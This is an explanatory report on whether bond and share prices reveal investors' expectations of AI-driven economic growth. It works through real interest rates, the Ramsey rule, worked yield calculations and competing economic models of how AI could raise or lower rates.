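# Whether financial markets price in AI-driven growth, and what that means for shorting or hedging stocks

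## What it means for a market to price in AI-driven growth

Investors have priced in a future event when current prices already reflect their expectation of it. Shares in a drug company, for example, tend to rise as approval of a new drug becomes more likely, so the approval itself may hardly move them. Similarly, if investors expected artificial intelligence to multiply world output within a couple of decades, they would pay different prices for bonds and shares today. Economists have looked for signs of this expectation in bond and share prices, but they disagree about what they have found, and some doubt that prices could reveal it at all.

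In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded on 31 March, the University of Virginia economist Basil Halperin described people in San Francisco who were moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, because they believed something like another industrial revolution would come soon. The 30-year real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation) was 2.75% that morning. Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within historical norms and nothing like what one would see if investors at large shared that belief. The rate had risen to 2.973% at a US government bond auction on 20 August, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), still far below the growth rates that some AI researchers forecast.

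### How much growth people expect

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy or on human survival rivals that of the industrial revolution. AI that killed everyone would therefore count as transformative, even though it made no one richer. Some writers define the term by growth alone. Ajeya Cotra, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for example, used it for AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year.

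Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, a threshold Tom Davidson examined in a report for Open Philanthropy. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years and be about 50 times its starting size after 15 years.

Forecasts of how much AI might add to annual economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates. The lowest, 0.07 percentage points, comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the highest, 30 points, comes from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. Ten of the 14 are 1.5 points or lower. However, GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years.

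People inside the AI industry tend to give high growth forecasts. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of their statements. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30% and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they regard 4–5% as a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They argue that double-digit growth needs several conditions to hold at once, including that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy and that people keep spending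 on the automated goods instead of turning to things that machines cannot supply.

Even a single-digit growth rate implies a large change over time. An economy that grows 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

Most economists expect less still. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about the future of the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median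 forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0% (the range comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title). The survey closed in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect the AI advances later that year.

Scenarios from Anthropic's economists cover a similarly wide range. *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, models US output in 2030 as 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. Only the last scenario has double-digit growth, at 15% a year, and it would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

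Karger and colleagues found in their survey that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. An investor can therefore expect highly capable AI and still consider a 30-year bond paying 3% above inflation fairly priced, so such a yield does not show that investors doubt the technology.

### How a price contains a forecast

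A financial asset is a claim on future payments. What it is worth today, its present value, depends on how large those payments will be and on how much less a buyer will give for money that arrives later. The discount rate measures the second of these: it is the annual rate at which investors mark down a future payment to value it now. At a discount rate of 5%, a payment of $105 due in one year has a present value of $100. For a payment due in t years the rule is

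present value = payment / (1 + discount rate)^t

Over long periods, the discount rate greatly affects how much a future payment is worth today. A payment of $100 due in 30 years is worth about $41 today at a rate of 3%, and less than $6 at 10%.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, with payments fixed in advance. Its yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it to maturity, the date of the final repayment. Because the payments are fixed, a lower price means a higher yield. For example, the US government sold a bond in February 2026 at a yield of 2.473%, according to TipsWatch. That yield implies a price of about $98 per $100 of face value. When the Treasury sold more of the same bond in August, the yield was 2.973% and buyers paid $88.32, before an adjustment for inflation. The yield had risen by half a percentage point, and the price had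 fallen by roughly a tenth.

Most bonds promise fixed sums, and their yields are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for inflation. The ordinary 30-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.295% on 23 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), but a buyer cannot know how much those dollars will buy in 2056. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, remove most of that uncertainty. The Treasury raises their principal (the sum it pays interest on and eventually repays) in line with the consumer price index, so the yield on TIPS is a real interest rate.

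Comparing the two kinds of bond is a simple example of reading a forecast from prices. On 3 December 2026, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% and the ordinary ten-year Treasury note yielded 5.08% (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The gap of 2.13 percentage points is roughly the average annual inflation that investors expected over the next decade. If they had expected much more, they would have sold the ordinary notes and bought TIPS until the gap widened. Consumer prices had risen by 4.1% in the year to October, so investors evidently expected inflation to fall.

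Expected growth is harder to infer from bond prices than expected inflation, because the US Treasury sells no bond whose payments rise with economic growth. Economists instead infer it from the real interest rate, which most of their models predict will rise when people expect to be much richer. A bond's length determines how many years of expectations its yield reflects. Someone with money to lend for 30 years can buy a 30-year bond or lend for one year at a time, 30 times. If either choice looked clearly better, investors would move their money into it and its return would fall, so the 30-year yield should be close to the average of the one-year rates that investors expect over the whole period.

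Suppose investors expect real rates of 3% for ten years and then, because of an AI boom, 15% for the next twenty. A ten-year bond would still yield 3%, but a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end would yield about 10.9%. Even though the boom is a decade away, each $100 of that payment would cost less than $5 today, compared with $41 if they expected rates to stay at 3%. Economists looking for beliefs about AI in bond prices therefore focus mostly on the longest bonds.

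But a yield also includes compensation for risk and for the chance that a bond will be hard to sell quickly, so it is not a pure forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose essay on the Effective Altruism Forum started much of the debate about AI and interest rates, acknowledge that this makes TIPS yields imperfect measures of real rates. A shift of a few tenths of a percentage point could have many causes besides beliefs about growth.

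### What a share price adds

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, which the company pays out as dividends. Nobody fixes dividends in advance, so valuing a share means forecasting the payments as well as discounting them. The simplest method assumes that dividends grow at a constant rate for ever. Write D for next year's dividend, g for its annual growth rate and r for the discount rate. The present values of the successive dividends are then D/(1+r), D(1+g)/(1+r)², and so on, each one (1+g)/(1+r) times the one before. As long as r is greater than g, this endless series adds up to

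price = D / (r − g)

If a share will pay a $4 dividend next year, its dividends grow 3% a year, and the discount rate is 7%, the share is worth $4 / (0.07 - 0.03), or $100. Its price-dividend ratio, the price divided by the yearly dividend, is 25.

Investors discount shares at a higher rate than the yield on safe bonds because dividends can fall short of expectations. The extra return they expect from shares over safe bonds is called the equity premium. In the example, the 7% discount rate might consist of a 3% real interest rate and a 4% equity premium.

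The formula depends only on the difference between the discount rate, r, and the growth rate, g. A price-dividend ratio of 25 fits a discount rate of 7% with growth of 3%, but also 12% with 8%, so the ratio alone does not show how much growth investors expect. Since AI-driven growth could raise both r and g, it could push share prices up or down. The formula also breaks down when g reaches r, because the sum of discounted dividends becomes infinite. Permanent growth of 30% would require a discount rate above 30%, so models of an AI boom have to treat the boom as temporary.

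Share prices respond to stories about the distant future. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an imaginary memo from June 2028 in which AI had replaced masses of white-collar workers and spending had collapsed. The stock market fell at about the same time, though it is uncertain whether the memo caused the fall. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. He estimated that the payments that give a share its value arrive, on average, 10 or 20 years in the future, when weighted by their size.

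### Efficient markets, short sales and puts

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn unusually high returns for the risk they take. Competition between traders keeps prices this way. If published research showed that a bond was overpriced, traders who had read it would sell until the price fell, leaving no profit for anyone who acted later. Prices can still look badly wrong in hindsight, but if the hypothesis holds, nobody could have known that at the time from public evidence.

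A trader who thinks a price is too high can take a short position, usually by borrowing the asset and selling it. Someone who borrows a share, sells it for $100 and buys it back at $70 keeps $30, less the fee for the loan and any dividends owed to the lender. If the price rises to $250 instead, the trader loses $150, and the potential loss is unlimited because there is no cap on the price. Traders can also short bonds, and a short position in long-term Treasuries gains when yields rise.

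A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose an option to sell a share at $90 costs $4. If the share falls to $60, the holder gains $30 on the sale, or $26 after the cost of the option. If the share stays above $90, the holder loses only the $4 premium. The buyer accepts a likely small loss in return for a large gain if the price falls far enough before the option expires.

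### Expectations, accuracy and profit

People arguing about AI and asset prices often conflate three questions: what investors expect, whether they are right, and whether a trader who disagrees with them can profit.

To infer investors' growth expectations from a price, economists need a theory that connects the price to growth, and two economists who disagree about the theory can interpret the same yield in opposite ways. Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of asset prices, crudely, as an average of investors' beliefs weighted by wealth, so a small group of rich believers counts for more than a large number of poor ones but may still be outweighed by pension funds and banks.

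Someone who accepts the efficient market hypothesis will treat investors' view of what AI will do as good evidence, though not as proof. Chow and colleagues, writing when the 30-year real rate was 1.6%, argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making a very large mistake. They found the first reading reasonable and described their argument as one model among several that people should consult. In 2026, Halperin was similarly sceptical about explosive growth in the next five or ten years, perhaps even twenty, but thought it quite possible later. The choice Chow and colleagues describe arises only for those who accept that low real rates reflect low expectations.

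Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong, traders could make "easily $1 trillion" in the US Treasury market alone. To make that money, a trader must forecast correctly and still hold the position when other investors change their minds. A short seller whose forecast for 2040 is correct can still run out of money in 2030. The profits would also be worthless if a catastrophe left nobody to spend them.

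A profitable trade does not prove that the forecast behind it was right. A trader who bet at the end of 2022 that the 30-year real rate would rise from 1.6% would probably have made a substantial profit by August 2026, even if AI had nothing to do with the increase. Some people also have reason to trade even if they agree with the market. A software engineer who expects AI to cut wages in the profession might want a hedge, which is a position that pays off when the holder's other wealth or income falls. A fairly priced asset can be worth buying for that engineer, just as fire insurance is for a homeowner who does not expect a fire.

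## The view that real interest rates rule out an early growth explosion

No well-funded betting market offers a long-range forecast of advanced AI. In *Basil Halperin*, an episode of the economists Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, Halperin described searching periodically for a market on advanced AI or very fast economic growth. The best result was a contract on the exchange Kalshi about whether an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. Websites such as Metaculus collect forecasts about AI, but the forecasters have no money at stake.

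Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect AI to make them very rich, or to kill them, have little reason to save. If investors at large held either belief, savings would be scarce and long-term real interest rates would be far higher than they are. They first made this argument in a January 2023 essay and expanded it that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). By December 2024 they had retitled the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and they revised it again in June 2026, keeping the same central claim throughout.

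Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explained in an appendix to the essay why they chose bonds over shares. Expecting either extinction or rapid growth pushes interest rates up, but the two beliefs could cancel out in a share index, because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might raise their price.

### From saving decisions to an interest rate

Someone with a dollar can spend it now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r and have 1 + r dollars' worth to spend next year. Economists call the benefit of spending a little more the marginal utility of consumption. They assume it falls as people spend more, so an extra $100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

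People also tend to prefer benefits sooner. Write ρ for the annual rate at which they discount next year's benefits for that reason, C₀ for spending this year, C₁ for spending next year, and MU for marginal utility. Someone who has saved the right amount gains equally from spending the last dollar now or lending it:

MU(C₀) = (1 + r) × MU(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

The person would do better to save less if the left side were larger, and to save more if the right side were larger. Economists call this equality the Euler equation.

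To get an interest rate from it, they need to specify how quickly marginal utility falls. The usual assumption is that MU(C) = C^(−1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, a measure of how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change. If σ is 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of an extra dollar. If σ is 0.5, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, so people are keener to even out their spending over time. If spending grows at a rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g)C₀, and the condition becomes

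1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that the logarithm of 1 + x is close to x when x is small, gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

The rule describes a whole economy, where people can't all borrow at once because every loan needs a lender. If everyone expects to be rich and tries to borrow against their future income, the interest rate rises until they no longer want to borrow. Consumption smoothing, the wish to spread spending over time, makes real rates depend on expected growth.

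With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year per person implies a real rate of 2%, which Chow and colleagues considered close to the level in rich countries in 2023. Growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%. Real rates in the data they examined had never exceeded 5%.

The size of the increase depends heavily on σ, which economists usually set between 0.2 and 2. At 0.5, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of 61%, and at 2 it would imply 16%. Even 16% is far above anything in the data, so the argument against a confidently expected boom doesn't depend on a precise value of σ.

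Uncertainty works in the other direction. If growth varies around its average according to a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale), the rule gains another term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. With σ = 1 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the real rate by half a point. People save more when they might end up poor, because an extra dollar would be worth most to them then. A technology that raised average growth slightly but made it much less predictable could therefore lower interest rates. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that expected growth would not raise rates if new products kept extra spending as valuable as it is now. Other economists have built models in which AI lowers rates.

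### Why extinction risk has the same effect

If there is a probability δ that nobody will be alive next year, a lender will enjoy the repayment only with probability 1 − δ. This multiplies the right side of the Euler equation by 1 − δ, so the interest rate has to rise to compensate. Chow and colleagues give the extreme example of someone who expects a 50% chance of human extinction within a year and the same income as now otherwise. If this person borrows $10 at a real rate of zero, the expected repayment is only $5. The loan stops being attractive when the rate reaches 100%, because the borrower then owes $20 if humanity survives, which makes the expected repayment $10.

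At more ordinary levels of risk, the real rate rises by about as much as the annual chance of extinction. A 10% chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, so it would raise the 30-year real rate by about 0.35 percentage points. An increase that small would be hard to distinguish from other influences on bond yields, even though many people would consider a 10% risk of extinction alarming.

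The prediction applies only to catastrophes that leave nobody to collect on the bond. A war or pandemic that left survivors in poverty would make savings more valuable to them, so fear of it could lower real rates.

Economists have little direct evidence about how extinction risk affects interest rates, since nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer than they thought. A study of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that shortens life, found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely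 to finish college.

These studies support the claim that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They do not test whether investors notice a risk to everyone, or whether bond prices respond. They may also understate the effect of extinction risk, because people facing only their own death can still save for their children, and extinction would remove that motive.

### The evidence on growth and real rates

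The authors' simplest evidence is a set of charts comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds with the economic growth that followed. The data begin in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US. In all the charts, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years.

This is less evidence than you might expect from the number of points on the charts. The US data available at the time covered only 23 years, so most of the 20-year periods overlapped almost entirely. Growth in the four countries also tends to move together. Chow and colleagues used the charts to estimate that the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, but warned that they were taking the results "far too seriously".

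Chow and colleagues' main statistical test uses Consensus Economics surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Twice a year until 2014, and quarterly after that, the forecasters estimated growth and inflation over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues compared the growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates. For 14 countries, they measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds. For the larger group, they took the yield on ordinary government bonds and subtracted forecast inflation. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of the government's default risk.

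The results below are from the November 2023 draft. Each number is the change in the real rate, in percentage points, associated with a one-point increase in expected growth. The first number in each pair uses expected consumption growth, and the second uses expected GDP growth.

| What the authors compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
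| Changes between consecutive surveys | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.89 |

All 16 estimates are positive, and 15 are statistically significant at the 5% level. The authors most trust the 12 estimates that compare changes, because a country's default risk and other lasting traits can distort the level of its real rate. Those 12 average 0.53.

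An average of 0.53 implies a σ of about 1.9. An increase in growth from 2% to 30% would then raise the real rate by about 15 percentage points, roughly half the increase implied by the authors' usual assumption of σ = 1. However, the surveys contain nothing resembling a growth explosion. To limit the influence of outliers, the authors excluded cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys (they report that including them leaves the estimates positive and mostly significant). Applying the results to 30% growth requires assuming that a relationship observed for small changes also holds for one more than 50 times as large.

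Growth forecasts also explain little of the movement in real rates, only 1% to 10% in the comparisons of changes. A very large change in expected growth might still outweigh the other influences on rates, as Chow and colleagues argue, but a change of a percentage point or two could easily go unnoticed.

The forecasts are also flawed. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) used survey data with the same coverage and found that forecasters overreact more when predicting further ahead. If investors' expectations are steadier than the forecasters', real rates will respond weakly to the surveys even when they respond strongly to investors' expectations. The true relationship could then be stronger than the table suggests.

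A correlation between expected growth and real rates could also arise because a third factor, such as an ageing population, affects both. To address this, Chow and colleagues planned a test using news about patents. An unexpectedly valuable group of new patents should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to current interest rates, so if real rates then rose, growth expectations would be the likely cause. They list this test among their evidence in the introduction to the 2023 draft. In the section meant to report it, they write that new patents raise both future growth and real interest rates, but add only "In progress" and give no estimate. In the December 2024 abstract, they nevertheless state that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates, and attribute the finding to the cross-country data.

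Other economists have found a weak or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026) that those studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. Chow and colleagues think the inflation measures explain the disagreement. Many earlier studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation, and such estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, for example, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

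Short-term rates are misleading for a different reason. When a central bank raises interest rates to control inflation, it slows the economy for a year or two, so high real rates coincide with low growth. This effect should fade over a decade or more as prices and wages adjust. The explanation is plausible and supports using long-term bonds, but it also means that the best evidence for the theory covers a few decades and comes mostly from one group of researchers.

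### What the authors' own model implies

Chow and colleagues built a simple model to find out how different AI timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, would affect interest rates. In the model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. They began with probabilities based on Cotra's 2022 forecast: 2% a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. Growth is 1.8% a year until the AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. They set σ to 1 and ρ to 1%.

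The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual rate was 1.6%. Because the model's rate is too high even without AI, the authors focused on the difference between its two rates, about three percentage points.

They then varied the timelines. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the 30-year rate by 0.5 percentage points, and a 20% chance raises it by 1.1 points. A 50% chance by 2032, with the same annual probability afterwards, raises it by 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 raises it by 13 points. The risk of extinction makes little difference. Under Cotra's timelines, going from no chance of extinction to certain extinction when the AI arrives only raises the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%.

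From these numbers the authors concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years and not particularly likely even within 30 to 50 years. They therefore believed that either it was still far off or investors were badly wrong.

The conclusion about ten years is stronger than the model supports. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in each ten-year period, there is a one-in-eight chance that it still hasn't arrived after 30 years. If it has a 50% chance in each five-year period, that falls to one in 64. The large increases in interest rates therefore come from forecasts in which transformative AI is almost certain to arrive during the life of the bond. Someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving within a decade, and will otherwise take a very long time, also has a short timeline, but that belief would affect a 30-year yield much less.

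### How much probability a 30-year yield allows

A simpler calculation, made for this report, shows why. Suppose a 30-year inflation-linked bond makes a single payment at maturity and would yield 2% without transformative AI. In the AI scenario, real rates stay at 2% for 15 years and then jump to 31% as growth reaches 30%. The simple average over the 30 years is 16.5%, or 15.6% with compounding.

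Investors don't know which scenario will occur, so they pay a price that averages the bond's value in each, weighted by probability. Without AI, a payment of $100 in 30 years is worth about $55 today. In the AI scenario, it is worth little more than $1. If investors give the AI scenario a 10% chance, they will pay 90% of $55 plus 10% of $1, or just under $50. A bond at that price yields about 2.35%. Averaging the two yields instead would give about 3.4%, which is wrong because investors average the value of the payment.

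The table shows the yield for other probabilities, and for a second scenario in which the boom starts after five years instead of 15.

| Probability of the boom | 30-year yield, boom after year 15 | 30-year yield, boom after year 5 | 10-year yield, boom after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 10% | 2.35% | 2.36% | 2.76% |
| 20% | 2.74% | 2.76% | 3.58% |
| 50% | 4.30% | 4.38% | 6.60% |
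| 90% | 9.44% | 10.07% | 13.05% |
| 100% | 15.59% | 25.65% | 15.59% |

A modest chance of an enormous boom has little effect on a bond's yield because the bond can't lose more than its whole value. Even if the boom made the bond worthless, a 10% chance of it would reduce the price by only 10%. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to the yield. The yield rises steeply only when investors see little chance of avoiding the boom, because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the case where no boom happens. A real yield of 2% or 3% is therefore strong evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of an early boom, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 5% or 20% chance.

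This also explains why the model is so insensitive to the chance of extinction. An extra $100 has almost as little value to a bondholder who becomes extremely rich as to one who dies.

The results do not depend much on σ either. If σ is 1.9, as the authors' regressions imply, real rates during the boom would be about 17% instead of 31%. A 50% chance of a boom after year 15 would then give a 30-year yield of 4.0% instead of 4.3%, and the result for a 10% chance would hardly change.

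In the authors' model, a 20% chance by 2043 adds 1.1 points to the yield, while a 20% chance in the table adds about 0.7. The model's figure is higher because its annual probabilities continue after 2043, so a 20% chance by that year grows to about 30% by the time a 30-year bond is repaid. A 30% chance that a bond becomes worthless adds about 1.2 points to its yield, close to the model's 1.1. The two calculations therefore agree on how interest rates respond to beliefs about AI, but the authors emphasised forecasts with much higher probabilities.

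### Why shorter bonds are a better test of early arrival

A 30-year yield gives almost no information about when a boom would begin. In the table, a 20% chance of a boom gives a yield of 2.74% if the boom starts after year 15 and 2.76% if it starts after year 5, because a boom at either time would wipe out nearly all of the bond's value.

A ten-year bond's yield would differ between the two cases. A boom that began after the bond had been repaid would not affect it, but a 20% chance of one starting after year 5 would raise its yield to about 3.6%. The same loss of value also raises a shorter bond's yield more, because investors have only ten years to make it up. So if investors thought an early boom was reasonably likely, ten-year real yields should be higher than 30-year ones, unless other influences hid the difference.

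At the end of 2022, the ten-year and 30-year US real rates were both 1.6%. That is some evidence that investors did not expect a boom within a few years, and it fits the authors' view that investors were rejecting very short timelines. But other factors also affect the gap between the two yields. Central banks' decisions affect ten-year yields more than 30-year yields, and investors often want extra compensation for holding longer bonds. In the table, a 10% chance of a boom after five years puts the ten-year yield only 0.4 percentage points above the 30-year yield, and extra compensation of that size on the 30-year bond would hide the difference.

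### Reading the rate in March 2026

By the end of March 2026, the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%. If it would have been 2% without AI, the calculation above allows about a 20% chance of a growth explosion within the life of the bond. The same method works for other starting points, by treating the bond as worthless after a boom:

probability ≈ 1 − ((1 + yield without AI) / (1 + observed yield))^30

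The probability is about 40% if the yield without AI would have been 1%, and zero if it would have been 2.75%. Nobody observes this yield, and past rates are not enough to determine it. The 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and was below zero as late as March of that year. These probabilities also include the chance of extinction, which would make the bond worthless too.

The increase in real interest rates since the end of 2022 was 1.15 percentage points, about what the authors' model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. If AI had caused all of it, investors would have started taking transformative AI considerably more seriously. But in the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said the rise in long-term real rates since the depths of the pandemic was probably due to monetary policy and efforts to control inflation. Halperin also thought borrowing by technology companies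 was probably already raising rates. Meta, for example, had issued a bond of about $27 billion. Companies borrow to build data centres because they expect to earn money from them, and they can expect that without anyone expecting the whole economy to grow by 30% a year.

In that interview, Halperin said that growth above 10% would certainly push up interest rates a lot, and that current rates counted against such growth arriving soon. Halperin did not conclude that investors expect nothing unusual from AI, because growth of 5% would be astounding by US standards but hard to detect in interest rates. By the same calculation, if the 30-year yield would be 2% without AI, a 20% chance that growth rises to 5% after year 15 would add only about 0.3 percentage points to it.

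## The view that interest rates cannot reveal what markets expect of AI

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one household, which earns all the wages, owns the companies and holds the bonds. This household saves only to spend later, trusts the government to repay it, and values an extra dollar less as its measured spending rises. Several economists have dropped one or another of these assumptions and found that investors could expect fast growth from AI while safe real rates stayed flat or fell. Some wanted to explain why Treasury yields have tended to fall around new AI model releases, which is puzzling if the rule holds. If one of their economic models describes the economy well, a real yield of 3% is weak evidence about how much growth investors expect.

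### When bond buyers miss the boom

Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. A year later, AI has raised output to 111, but workers' income has fallen to 59.4 because machines do some of their jobs. Owners now receive 51.6, an increase of 29%. If everyone spends what they receive, with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, workers would be willing to lend at a real rate of zero, while owners would pay about 30% to borrow. The Ramsey rule, applied to the economy's average growth of 11%, gives a rate of 12%, which matches neither group's rate.

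Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in 2026 around this kind of division. In the model, AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reproduces the paper's abstract.

Maresca drops the assumption of a single household. Some people in the model live on wages and cannot buy risky assets. When they expect AI to take their wages, they save more, in what Maresca calls a "desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their savings go into safe assets, which raises bond prices and pushes the safe rate down. Owners of capital receive the gains from AI, and the prospect of those gains raises the expected return on shares rather than bonds.

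Maresca finds that yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. We would also expect only a small fall if investors were unsure that the boom would happen. Suppose the safe rate is 2% and there is a 20% chance that it drops to zero after 15 years. By the method used earlier for a growth explosion, a 30-year bond would yield about 1.8%. That yield would give an economist no reason to suspect that anything unusual was coming.

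The model depends on owners not borrowing much. With safe rates near zero and shares expected to return over 20%, owners would want to sell their bonds and borrow more to buy shares. The safe rate stays low only if something limits their borrowing, or if shares are so risky that owners hesitate to take on debt. Cautious savers must also be able to buy all the bonds owners want to sell. In reality, many workers own shares through their pensions, and pension funds can move money from bonds to shares. An equity premium above 20% would give the funds a strong reason to do so, unless shares had become several times riskier.

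### Why a race to own AI raises rates instead

A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had also started from households' fear of losing wages, but reached the opposite result. In its model, households are identical and all can own capital. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces every worker, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Each household then receives a share of the AI labour that depends on how much capital it owned at that moment. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labour and the income from it.

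Capital therefore gives its owner two benefits, an ordinary return and a claim on future AI labour, while a bond pays only interest. If bonds paid the same as capital's ordinary return, every household would try to borrow to buy capital, so the interest rate has to rise until nobody wants to.

Maresca calculated interest rates using two sets of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. One is based on Cotra's forecasts and the other on those from the Metaculus website, which put more weight on the next few years.

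| How AI labour depends on wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| In proportion to the fourth power of wealth | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The first row is equivalent to the model of Chow and colleagues without extinction. There, the prospect of AI raises the 30-year rate but hardly affects the one-year rate. A race to own AI raises both, because households want capital before the AI arrives. The last row makes the division of AI labour still more unequal, which adds much less.

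Because every household saves more to get a larger share of AI labour, each gives up spending but ends up with the same share as before. In the baseline case, households initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. They compete this hard partly because the total amount of AI labour is fixed. If investors could add to it by building more data centres, a household could get more AI labour without taking it from anyone else.

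Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates in the two models depends on who can own capital. In both, people respond to AI by trying to save. In the 2025 model they can buy the asset that will benefit from AI, so bonds must pay a high rate to attract buyers. In the 2026 model the frightened savers can't buy that asset, so they buy bonds instead and accept almost no interest.

The increase in interest rates also depends on what counts as wealth when AI arrives. In the 2025 model, households get AI labour only by holding capital. If bonds counted equally, perhaps because people could exchange them for capital just in time, bonds would offer the same advantage, and their rates would follow the ordinary return on capital. That return falls in the model as households accumulate capital, so most of the increase in interest rates would disappear.

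According to Blockworks, Maresca wrote that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Real one-year rates near 16% would be obvious, so investors are evidently not in a race as intense as the one in the 2025 model. The 2026 model is much harder to rule out from bond yields, because it implies yields close to ordinary ones.

### Saving by the rich

Interest rates might also fall if the people who gain most from AI save most of their gains. The Ramsey rule assumes that people save only to spend later, but *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) assumes that owners of capital also value wealth for its own sake. Workers in this model own nothing and spend their wages. As AI takes over their tasks, income moves to owners, who save a larger fraction of their wealth as they get richer. Economists call this excess saving a savings glut.

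Once the economy has settled down and spending has stopped growing, the real rate in the model is

r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for itself. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If AI made the owners five times as wealthy, it would be about 0.7%.

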